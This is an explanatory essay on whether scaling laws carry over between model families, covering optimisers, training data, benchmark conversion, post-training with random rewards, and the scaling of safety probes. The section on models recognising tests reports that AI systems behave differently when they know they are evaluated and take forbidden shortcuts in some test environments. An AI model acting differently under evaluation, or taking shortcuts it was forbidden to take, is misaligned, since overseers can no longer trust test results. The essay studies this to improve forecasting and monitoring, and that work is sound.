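*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports over 250 training runs with five optimisers, including AdamW, the usual choice, and newer ones such as Muon and Scion. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 30 to 200 tokens per parameter.

The team got very different values when it fitted each optimiser separately. AdamW had α = 0.49, β = 0.38 and E = 2.11, while Scion had α = 0.34, β = 0.24 and E = 1.80. The two fits predict similar losses of 2.47 and 2.45 at 500 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, which is within the range the team trained, but they predict 2.14 and 1.93 at 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The fitted values trade off against each other, as in the Chinchilla fits, and this matters much more when a forecaster extrapolates. *Skaling* (2026) notes that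 E is especially hard to estimate.

Volkova and colleagues therefore fitted all five parameters on AdamW, held them fixed, and gave every other optimiser just two factors:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

A ρ_D of 2 means the optimiser gets as much from each token as AdamW does from two. This is the data saving derived earlier in another form, since ρ_D equals the ratio of AdamW's B to the other optimiser's B, raised to 1/β. To test this law, the team fitted it on models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. Its error was less than half that of the separate fits for every optimiser.

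This makes sharing exponents good forecasting practice, but it is weak evidence that the exponents are equal. With few runs, a slightly wrong assumption can predict better than a correct but noisy estimate. Within the fitted range, the shared law fit worse, with errors of up to 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ compared with about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the separate fits.

The team repeated the experiment in a second setting, with a different architecture and a different dataset. In both settings ρ_N stayed close to 1, so choosing another optimiser mostly changed data efficiency:

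| Optimiser | ρ_D, OLMo-2 architecture on ClimbMix | ρ_D, Llama architecture on FineWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

Volkova and colleagues describe the two sets of values as similar, but the differences matter for forecasting. Muon saves 52% of the tokens in one setting and 29% in the other, and falls from second place to third. The size of an optimiser's advantage may therefore not carry over even if the exponents do. Architecture and data changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the differences.

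### A change of training text

Losses on different datasets are not directly comparable, because some text is easier to predict. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a formula that converts one into the other. They trained 528 models of one architecture on six datasets, ranging from web pages to pure code, and paired models with the same N and D. The losses L₀ and L₁ on two datasets followed

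L₁ − E₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ

If κ = 1, the datasets share their exponents and K changes only the coefficients. Otherwise, κ multiplies both exponents. Across all pairs, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Both extremes of κ came from pairing a code dataset with a general text mixture. The exponents therefore changed less than the coefficients, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues warn that treating κ as 1 makes extrapolations substantially worse.

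Their method is one of the clearest successes of transfer. Curves fitted on runs of up to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs extrapolated well to 3.3-billion-parameter models trained with 20 times as much compute. With only eight models trained on a new dataset, translating an existing relation gave substantially better predictions than fitting a new one. The architecture and training code were the same throughout, so a forecaster can't assume the same accuracy when those change too.

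Larger changes in the text can move an exponent much further. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity. In the simplest text, each token depended only on the one before it. The others were samples from language models with one or two layers. The average size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.55 and then 0.50, while the average data exponent fell only from 0.55 to 0.47 and then 0.46. Real text in the same setting also gave a size exponent of about 0.5. The result shows that data can change an exponent, but it doesn't show that realistic data choices change it by much, because the models are tiny and the simplest text is nothing like what developers use.

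*Meta-Scaling Laws* covers a different case, in which transforming the data loses information. If ρ is the share of the task-relevant information that survives, its formula multiplies the data penalty by ρ^(−ν) and adds κ(1 − ρ)^μ to the floor E (this κ is unrelated to the one above). For next-token prediction it reports ν ≈ 0.19, so losing a fifth of the information raises the data penalty by about 4%. More data can make up for that increase, but not for the higher floor. A constant data saving therefore requires equal floors as well as equal exponents. The family with the higher floor needs ever more tokens as the target loss approaches that floor, and it cannot get below the floor with any number of tokens.

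### Are the exponents universal?

If, as Liu and Gore hypothesise, exponents are fixed and only coefficients vary, forecasting across families would be much easier. Their hypothesis fits the optimiser results, and they cite Muon as an example of a constant-factor speed-up. They report that fits with a free exponent on four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37 for training time, close to the predicted one-third. They expect mixture-of-experts models, and models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, to have different coefficients but the same exponents.

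*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) collects opposing evidence from several fields, in studies where the architecture or optimiser appears to change the exponent. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building the symmetries of the problem into the architecture changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute. On hierarchical artificial languages, convolutional networks improved faster with scale than transformers did. In a simplified regression model, changing the optimiser altered the exponent for model size. A language model that ran its middle layers twice had a steeper compute curve than one that ran them once, but the two also differed in width, number of experts and attention.

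Wang explains how both patterns could arise by treating a task as a long list of things to learn, ranked by how much loss each removes, with item j removing an amount proportional to j^(−b). If resources R are enough to learn the first R^ρ items, where ρ is a growth rate, the remaining loss falls as R^(−ρ(b−1)). Two systems with the same ρ therefore have the same exponent, even if one is always further down the list. Changing ρ changes the exponent, which for b = 1.6 is 0.6 when ρ = 1 and 0.15 when ρ = 0.25. A system that skips an early item and learns many later ones can do better than this formula predicts.

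Much of the evidence on each side does not test the other side's claim. The exponents that Wang lists come largely from small or specialised systems, while Liu and Gore make their claim about large language models that have trained for long enough. Liu and Gore suggest that data-dependent exponents belong to an early phase of training, when the model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. This could reconcile the two views, including the results of Barkeshli and colleagues. But unless the two sides agree beforehand on how to recognise the later phase, defenders of the hypothesis can dismiss any different exponent by saying that the models had not reached it.

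The fitted exponents also differ from the predicted one-third. Merrill and colleagues' free estimates of β agree with each other, but at 0.21 to 0.23 they are well below that value. The true exponent could be different, or the estimate of E could be off. The same Chinchilla data gave 0.28 in the original fit and 0.37 in the corrected one, on either side of one-third. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted those data separately at each model size and found data exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6, so a single exponent may be an approximation even within one family. A first test that needs little compute would be to refit the published Olmo Hybrid results with both exponents set to one-third and see whether the predictions for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models get better or worse.

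A decisive test of whether two families share an exponent needs much more data than most studies have. Suppose two families have the same data penalty at some token count, but their exponents are 0.30 and 0.33. After a hundredfold increase in tokens, their penalties differ by 15%. If the penalty is then about 0.075, as in Chinchilla, the difference is 0.011 in a loss of about 2, or roughly 0.6%. Repeated runs of one recipe can vary by 3.5%. Researchers would therefore need many runs per family over a wide range of N and D. They should also state in advance how small a difference counts as equality, because overlapping confidence intervals are not enough to show that the exponents are equal.

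The test at 1.5 billion parameters was too close to the fitted range to show whether the exponents are universal or differ between families. Predictions at a much larger scale would be more informative than a closer fit at small scale. If the exponents are universal, fixing them should keep improving forecasts at longer extrapolations. If they differ, forecasts that use shared exponents should eventually drift from the measured results in a consistent direction for each family.

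Wang proposes a stricter version that crosses two combinations of architecture and optimiser with two tasks. Researchers would measure how quickly each combination learns the parts of each task, without looking at the loss curves, then predict from those measurements which combination will have the steeper curve. The strongest evidence would be a predicted reversal, in which one combination improves faster on the first task and the other on the second, because a fixed exponent can't produce that result. Nobody has run the experiment yet, and Wang suggests starting with a small system in which researchers can directly observe what has been learned.

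### From loss to benchmark scores

A forecaster who predicts the loss correctly still has to convert it into a test score. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to test what affects this conversion. They plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, then changed one element at a time. Changing the pre-training data shifted the curve substantially. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which has a recurrent design, barely moved it, as did changing the model size or optimiser settings. These results are further evidence for putting a square on the link from loss to test performance when the data differ, and some reason to omit it when only the architecture differs.

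The Olmo Hybrid runs suggest some caution about leaving out architecture. The hybrid needed 35% fewer tokens to match the transformer's loss on web text but 49% fewer to match its accuracy on MMLU, so at equal loss it must have scored higher on MMLU. This is only one pair of runs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the answers, while Merrill and colleagues measured accuracy, so the two findings don't strictly conflict.

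Using loss also hides irregularities that appear in accuracy. Mamba never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark, but its loss on the correct answers still followed a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined performance on 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, or was too noisy to predict. Some tasks improved suddenly, which counted as unpredictable because it doesn't fit a linear relation with transformed loss.

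Even the choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same. A forecaster who measures every family's loss on the same text should therefore also check whether another text gives the same ranking.

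Lourie and colleagues also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and some of their training data. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell with scale in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ showed a trend in only one study, because the other study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. More models would resolve disagreements like the one on BoolQ, but to avoid the kind seen on CommonsenseQA, the forecaster must know exactly how the target family's developer will run the test.

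### Two developers, two answers

The best-known disagreement between developers was about how large a model should be for a given amount of compute, C. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. With a thousand times more compute, the model would be about 155 times larger under the first rule, but only about 32 times larger and trained on far more data under the second.

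Later work found that much of this apparent difference in scaling between the two companies' models came from how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding layers, which hold most of a small model's parameters. This greatly lowers the count for small models but hardly changes it for large ones. In a two-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, increasing the width from 64 to 2,048 units multiplies the non-embedding parameters by about 1,000 but the total by only 50 or 60. The best model size therefore seems to rise faster with compute when the parameter count excludes embeddings.

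Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement within a single set of two-layer models. When they counted all parameters, the best model size and number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate. When they left out the embeddings, the exponents were 0.74 for model size, which is close to Kaplan's result, and 0.39 for tokens. They did not have to change the learning-rate schedule, which earlier studies had identified as another cause, though they suggest that the schedule may matter more in deeper networks.

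Omitting the floor E can also create a false difference between exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting it nearly halved the size exponent for the Pythia family. Before concluding that another developer's models have a different exponent, a forecaster should refit both families' raw results with the same formula and the same definition of N. This is often impossible because only the fitted values are public.

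### A change of post-training

Post-training experiments rarely cover enough scales to refit a scaling curve, but they can show whether the gain from a method carries over to another family. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems such as mathematics questions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the rewarded responses more likely. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points and correct rewards by 29.1, so most of the apparent benefit did not depend on the reward being right.

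The same treatment did little for models from other families or made them worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or even harmed it. They improved Qwen's own instruction-tuned version only marginally. A forecaster who had measured the method only on the Qwen base model would have overestimated its effect on the other models.

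In one of several explanations, *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to a step in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can change the model. This step can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards carry no information. Qwen often reasoned by writing code without running it, and the share of its responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Other families lacked a habit that was both common and useful.

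The rival explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%, according to figures collected in *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and on an uncontaminated benchmark only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training leads the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. Some of the gain may also be due to an artificially low starting score, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the prompt format lowered the base model's initial score.

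*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the limiting step is too weak to explain the gains, and that stronger models in other families can also benefit from random rewards. It also points out that its training problems do not appear among Qwen's listed sources, but this doesn't rule out the memorisation account, which concerns the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, algorithm settings and models.

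A more tightly controlled experiment shows that the starting model itself affects the outcome of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens, and another from 5 billion tokens into the next phase, which used different data. Both were trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference therefore had to come from what the model had learned between the two checkpoints. That extra training added only about 0.13% to the token count, so the checkpoints would fall at almost the same point on a curve plotted against compute.

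## Checking whether safety measurements scale alike across families

Most scaling studies forecast loss or benchmark accuracy, but a safety team may need to forecast, for example, how well a monitor will detect harmful requests on a new model. Wu and Wei (2026) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* on enough model families to compare their scaling curves.

### What a probe measures

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Probes add almost no computation to running a model, so developers can use them to check every input and output in real time. But each new model needs its own probe, and someone has to label the examples the probe learns from.

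Wu and Wei evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Probe error is 1 − AUROC, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. At an error of 0.05, the probe ranks one in twenty such pairs incorrectly.

They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 32 to a million labels per model. The probes had to detect six things: false statements, sycophancy (an assistant agreeing with a user's false claim), breaches of a content policy, harmful requests, harmful requests hidden in a jailbreak prompt, and harmful requests hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They built new datasets because the public ones were too easy. On the 14 public datasets they could check, a classifier that used only which words appeared reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. Examples in the new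 datasets come in pairs that differ only in the text that decides the label.

One type of probe read a single layer at the last token, and the other read every layer at every token. The results below are for the all-layer probe on the true-or-false task unless stated otherwise.

### One form, five slopes

With a million labels, the error fell as a power of model size:

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

Here E is the probe error, N is the number of parameters in billions, and A is the error at one billion. For the Qwen2.5 family, A was 0.147 and α was 0.216. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

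A second formula, the label law, adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1, so the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. When D = B/√N, the probe's error is halfway between 0.5 and its lowest value. Larger models therefore need fewer labels to reach this halfway point.

| Family | Models probed | Largest size ÷ smallest | α | Effect of doubling size on error | Labels for half the distance at 8B |
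|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.405 | × 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.335 | × 0.79 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.216 | × 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.174 | × 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.104 | × 0.93 | 510 |

Wu and Wei conclude that the same form holds in every family and only the constants change. No model's error was more than 0.018 from its family's line, and error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and family. But two of the five families provide little evidence that the line is straight. OLMo-3 has only two models, and a line fits any two points perfectly. Ministral-3 has only three models, all within a narrow range.

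The √N in the label law is also an approximation. When Wu and Wei fitted a separate exponent of N for each family, the estimates ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. Using √N for all five families hardly worsened the fit, but the error could grow in a forecast for a much larger model.

Some of the spread in α could come from measuring it over too few sizes. To check this, Wu and Wei refitted the size law to every run of adjacent Qwen2.5 sizes. Pairs of sizes gave α from −0.08 to 0.57, and runs of four gave 0.17 to 0.25. The slopes of OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the range that Qwen2.5 produced over similarly short spans, so they may not really differ from Qwen2.5's. The slopes of Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 are above that range, so a real difference is more likely.

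The size law also has no term for training data. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 early in pre-training to 0.111 in the released model, although the model's size stayed the same. If one developer increases training data with model size more than another does, its family will have a steeper slope even if size has the same effect in both families.

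### What the forecasts tested

Wu and Wei fitted the laws on at least three of a family's smallest models and predicted the error of the next larger one. With the largest number of labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. Because neighbouring models differ little, Wu and Wei compared the law with a baseline that repeats the error of the largest model in the fit. The law came within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

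The gap between the law and a baseline that repeats the last error was wider over a longer range. Fitted on the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, the law predicted the errors of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the baseline.

These forecasts are all for a larger model in a family already measured. None predicts the constants of an unseen family, and Wu and Wei say that researchers still need to probe a few sizes of a new family first.

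The closest they came to testing across families was a pooled fit that gave each type of probe one slope for all families and each combination of task and family its own level. They left out one model at a time and predicted its error. For the all-layer probe, predictions typically missed by 0.216 in the natural logarithm of the error, or about 24%. But the other models in the family stayed in the fit and set its level. The test therefore resembles forecasting for a new family with a slope from other families and a level from a few measurements of the new one.

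### The cost of borrowing a slope

Suppose a forecaster measures a probe error of 0.15 on one small model of a new family and wants to predict the error for a model 16 times larger, which is four doublings in size. Qwen2.5's slope gives a forecast of 0.15 × 0.86⁴ ≈ 0.082, Qwen3.5's gives 0.050, and Ministral-3's gives 0.112. A team that accepts errors up to 0.10 would approve the probe under the first two forecasts and reject it under the third.

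More generally, if the source family's exponent is α₁, the target's is α₂ and the size ratio is k, the forecast differs from the true value by a factor of k^(α₂ − α₁). A difference of 0.1 between the exponents produces a 15% error after two doublings in size and a 32% error after four. The anchor measurement doesn't reduce this error, because it determines A but not α.

The forecaster could probe a second model of the target family to measure its slope, but if the two sizes are close together, the measured slope may be worse than a borrowed one. With slopes from adjacent pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the same starting error of 0.15 would become anything from 0.031 to 0.188. Slopes fitted to three consecutive sizes narrow the range to between 0.068 and 0.113, and slopes fitted to four narrow it to between 0.076 and 0.094. Borrowing is also uncertain, because five known slopes give little indication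 of how far a sixth family's could lie outside their range.

Borrowing the label constant B from another family can be even more misleading. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the fitted laws predict a lowest error of about 0.094 in Qwen2.5 and 0.057 in Qwen3.5. With only 1,000 labels, the predicted errors rise to 0.32 and 0.11. A team that used Qwen3.5's constants to plan a small labelling project for a model like Qwen2.5 would get a poor monitor when it had expected a useful one.

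### From base models to deployed ones

Wu and Wei fitted their laws on base models, but deployed monitors are used on post-trained models. They checked the difference with the last-token probe on the true-or-false task. For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the base-model laws overpredicted the error in all 56 combinations of size and label count, by 0.084 on average. The post-trained 27-billion-parameter models of Qwen3.5 and its successor, Qwen3.6, had slightly higher errors than predicted by the line fitted to Qwen3.5 base models, by about 0.005. A correction learned on Qwen2.5 would therefore have made the forecasts for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 worse.

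The forecast for a mixture-of-experts model also depends on whether N counts all parameters or only those active for each token. For a model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, the line for dense Qwen3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 using the total count and 0.089 using the active count. The measured error was 0.044. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about three, more than the forecasts from the steepest and shallowest slopes in the earlier example.

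### When larger models do worse

Probe error fell with model size in every case, but some safety measurements get worse as models grow. Wu and Wei cite earlier studies in which sycophancy increased with model size. A forecaster therefore also needs evidence that a trend will have the same direction in other families.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for downward trends in several families. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, none of them safety tests, covering mathematics, reading, science and common sense. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outperformed models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28 points.

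Hakim reports a trend in the same direction for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models on all five benchmarks, but at different levels. Accuracy on the selected problems ranged from 52% to 94% across the benchmarks for Gemma and from 41% to 68% for Llama. If the finding is right, a forecaster could use the sign of the slope from another family but would still have to measure the level.

The selection of problems weakens this evidence. Hakim picked the 115 problems because the small models did better on them, then measured the gap with the same models. The gap was therefore certain to be positive, and some of its size is probably luck. Hakim counts eleven large models but lists only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all from Llama. With four models, one unlucky failure lowers their average accuracy on a problem by 25 points. A cleaner test would choose the problems using Llama models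 and measure the trend in the other families.

Hakim also concludes that the effect is independent of architecture, but all four families are similar transformers that differ mainly in details such as how they compute attention. The paper mentions mixture-of-experts versions of Qwen, but the Qwen models it lists are all dense. Recurrent models such as Mamba, or the hybrids that Merrill and colleagues trained, would be a much better test.

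The four families also share training practices, which could explain the pattern without any general law of scale. Hakim suggests that large models add errors by writing too much, possibly because human raters rewarded thorough answers during post-training. If that is the cause, the trend should recur in families with similar post-training and could disappear in others.

An experiment on seven of the models supports the link to long answers. When the prompt asked for brief answers, the large models' accuracy on the selected problems rose by 26 points. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, a 13-point lead for small models became an 8-point lead for large ones. Large models also overtook small ones on science questions from MMLU, so even the sign of a slope can depend on the prompt. On the BoolQ reading test, however, the small models' lead grew slightly.

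### Safety scores that track general capability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks were highly correlated with general capability. They warned that developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Probe error on the true-or-false task probably tracks capability too. One statement is about which army a man served in, and if a model has never learned this fact, the probe has little to find in its activations. That would explain why the error falls both with size and during pre-training. It can't be the whole explanation, because instruction tuning cut the error of the Qwen2.5 models by 13% to 40% without changing their size.

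If a safety score depends only on capability, it should carry over between families fairly well, and the forecaster needs only capability measurements from the target family. If the score also depends on how a developer trained its models to refuse requests or report mistakes, the forecaster has to mark it with a square in the selection diagram and get safety results from the target family.

The scores that transfer most easily may therefore be the least informative about a developer's safety work. This is a serious drawback when assessing whether a model will misuse a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, but not when measuring the capability itself.

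A high correlation across many models doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast for one of them. Suppose differences in capability produce a standard deviation of 20 points in a safety score, and differences between developers' safety training independently produce one of 5 points. The correlation between capability and the score is then 20/√(20² + 5²) ≈ 0.97. Among leading models of similar capability, where capability differences produce a standard deviation of only 3 points, the correlation is 3/√(3² + 5²) ≈ 0.51. A forecast from capability alone misses by about 5 points in both groups, but in the second group that error is larger than the 3-point variation due to capability.

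To check for this problem, a forecaster can compare models of equal capability from different developers. If their safety scores differ widely, fitting on more model sizes from the source families won't remove the error.

### When models recognise the test

A score can also change meaning between families if only one of them recognises that it is being tested. Traits that matter for oversight can change quickly as new models appear. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws on its own pre-release tests of models, which indicate that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

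Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. Let r be the share of test cases that a model recognises, q₁ its rate of unsafe actions in those cases and q₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

r·q₁ + (1 − r)·q₀

Suppose q₁ is 5% and q₀ is 20% at every size, while r rises from 10% in a small model to 50% in a medium one and 90% in a large one. The measured rate falls from 18.5% to 12.5% and then 6.5%. If the models never mistake real use for a test, their rate in real use stays at 20%, and the apparent safety improvement with scale comes entirely from larger models recognising the test more often. This is a problem of construct validity, because the test increasingly measures how models behave when they recognise a test, while the forecaster wants to know how they behave in use.

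The measured curve carries over only if r, q₁ and q₀ all change with scale in the same way in both families, or if the differences between families cancel. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models. A relation fitted on these developers' earlier models could therefore be wrong even for their next release.

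The effect of recognising a test on a model's behaviour can change just as fast. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on how often two successive Anthropic models took a forbidden shortcut in one test environment. Adding a line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The newer model's rate was 23 points lower than the older model's without the line and 46 points lower with it. Neither figure establishes how much better the newer model behaves in ordinary use.

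Recognizing an evaluation can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that all six models had lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable production situations. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them what it was testing moved the scores substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect objectives. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may be why it had an effect.

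Developers don't always publish what a forecaster needs to make a correction. Anthropic reported that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

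This problem probably affects Wu and Wei's probe results less, because their models only read fixed text and took no actions they could adjust. For behavioural tests, the most direct remedy is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen have started to do regularly. The comparison has to use models from the target family, since even the direction of the gap can differ between models, and it can't be made until the developer has deployed one.

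## Fitting one relation to many families

A family of three to five models is too small to fit its own curve, but a forecaster can fit a joint curve to a hundred models from a few dozen families by deciding which parameters all the families share. The forecaster doesn't need to measure a shared parameter in the target family, but has to assume that its value there is the same as in the others. Since 2024 researchers have made different choices about which parameters to share, mostly using public leaderboards, which score many developers' models on the same questions.

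### Sharing only the link from capability to task

Ruan and colleagues proposed what they call observational scaling laws in May 2024. They trained no models. Instead, they collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, the GSM8K mathematics problems and the HumanEval programming tasks. Their relation has three parts:

Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f

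σ⁻¹(e) ≈ w · S + v

Bᵢ is a model's error on benchmark i, and the weights γᵢ combine S, a short list of capability scores, into that error. C is training compute, and θ_f and ν_f are the slope and starting level of family f. The last line predicts e, the error on some other task. It uses σ⁻¹ to convert e to log-odds, the scale on which a sigmoid becomes a straight line.

Only the middle line depends on the family. Families may differ in their starting capability and in how quickly capability rises with compute, but two models with the same S should do equally well on the new task even if they come from different families. A selection diagram would show this with a square pointing to capability and none pointing to the score.

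The team obtained S using principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted averages that best reproduce a large table of scores. Three averages captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, the first average rose almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9), although most families had only a few points. Because S comes from benchmark scores, the method also works for models such as GPT-4 whose compute is secret.

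Putting the second line into the third gives an ordinary compute curve for each family:

σ⁻¹(e) ≈ (w · θ_f)·log C + (w · ν_f + v)

Ruan and colleagues use this curve to express any model's capability as the compute a Llama-2 model would need to match it. Similarly, a model from the invented family Q trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs matches a model from P trained with 10²³ FLOPs. But the slope and the position are both specific to each family, so other families provide no information about either. Forecasting an untrained model therefore requires at least two existing models from its family.

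### A test fixed in advance

The main test of the method used the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOPs) for fitting and the other 30 for testing. A family could have models in both sets, so the test mainly measured extrapolation to stronger models, not to unseen families.

The team forecast performance on four tasks, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, that earlier work had called emergent because performance seemed to jump with scale. Forecasts from S were accurate, and forecasts from compute were much worse. However, S came from the larger models' own benchmark scores, so the comparison shows that a finished model's results on some tests predict its results on another test better than its compute does. It doesn't show that anyone could have made the forecasts before those models were trained. There is less evidence for tasks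 where a model acts as an agent, because one of the two agent benchmarks had only GPT-4 in its test set.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B. The predictions remained accurate, and because the formulas were already published, nobody could tune them to the new results. But Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B came from developers whose earlier models were in the fit, and the predictions again used the new models' benchmark scores.

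Later work has tested the link from compute to capability more than the link from capability to task scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores attainable at a given compute drifted over time on a hard mathematics benchmark and on instruction-following, but were stable on four other benchmarks. This doesn't contradict the 2024 results, since Ruan and colleagues let the compute link differ between families. Newer models would contradict those results if they scored differently on a task from older models with the same S. That could easily happen if developers train on some benchmarks and not others, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions leave out such contamination.

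The original capability scores are also out of date. Six of the eight benchmarks come from the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face replaced because models' scores had begun to reach the ceiling. A forecaster today would have to rebuild S from harder tests.

### Sharing the slopes as well

To forecast a model before anyone trains it, a forecaster has to borrow something about how capability grows with scale. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, let families differ only in their starting level. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, skill k in family f is

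S_k = a_fk + b_k1·ln N + b_k2·ln D + b_k3·ln N·ln D

and the score on benchmark j is

y_j = s_j + (1 − s_j)·σ_j(λ_j · S + c_j)

Here s_j is the score for guessing, λ_j measures how much the benchmark draws on each skill, c_j sets the benchmark's difficulty, and σ_j is either the usual sigmoid or another rising curve learned from the data. Only the intercepts a_fk differ between families, and they measure a family's efficiency separately for each skill. If b_k1 = b_k2 and b_k3 = 0, skill depends only on ln(N·D), and so only on compute. The invented families P and Q, whose curves are equally steep but in different positions, are the simplest case.

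The last term in the skill formula lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it is trained on. On two of the harder benchmarks, larger Pythia models scored hardly better than small ones, while Qwen2 models, which had far more training data, improved steeply with size. The formula can produce both patterns from the same coefficients, although a forecaster who looked only at N would conclude that the families have different slopes.

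Sharing skills across benchmarks also reduces the number of parameters. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and F families, Sloth has 69 + 3F parameters, while fitting a separate compute curve to each benchmark, with a different position for each family, takes 36 + 12F. For 30 families, the totals are 159 and 396. Each new family adds three parameters to Sloth, and testing one model from that family on all 12 benchmarks gives 12 scores to estimate them.

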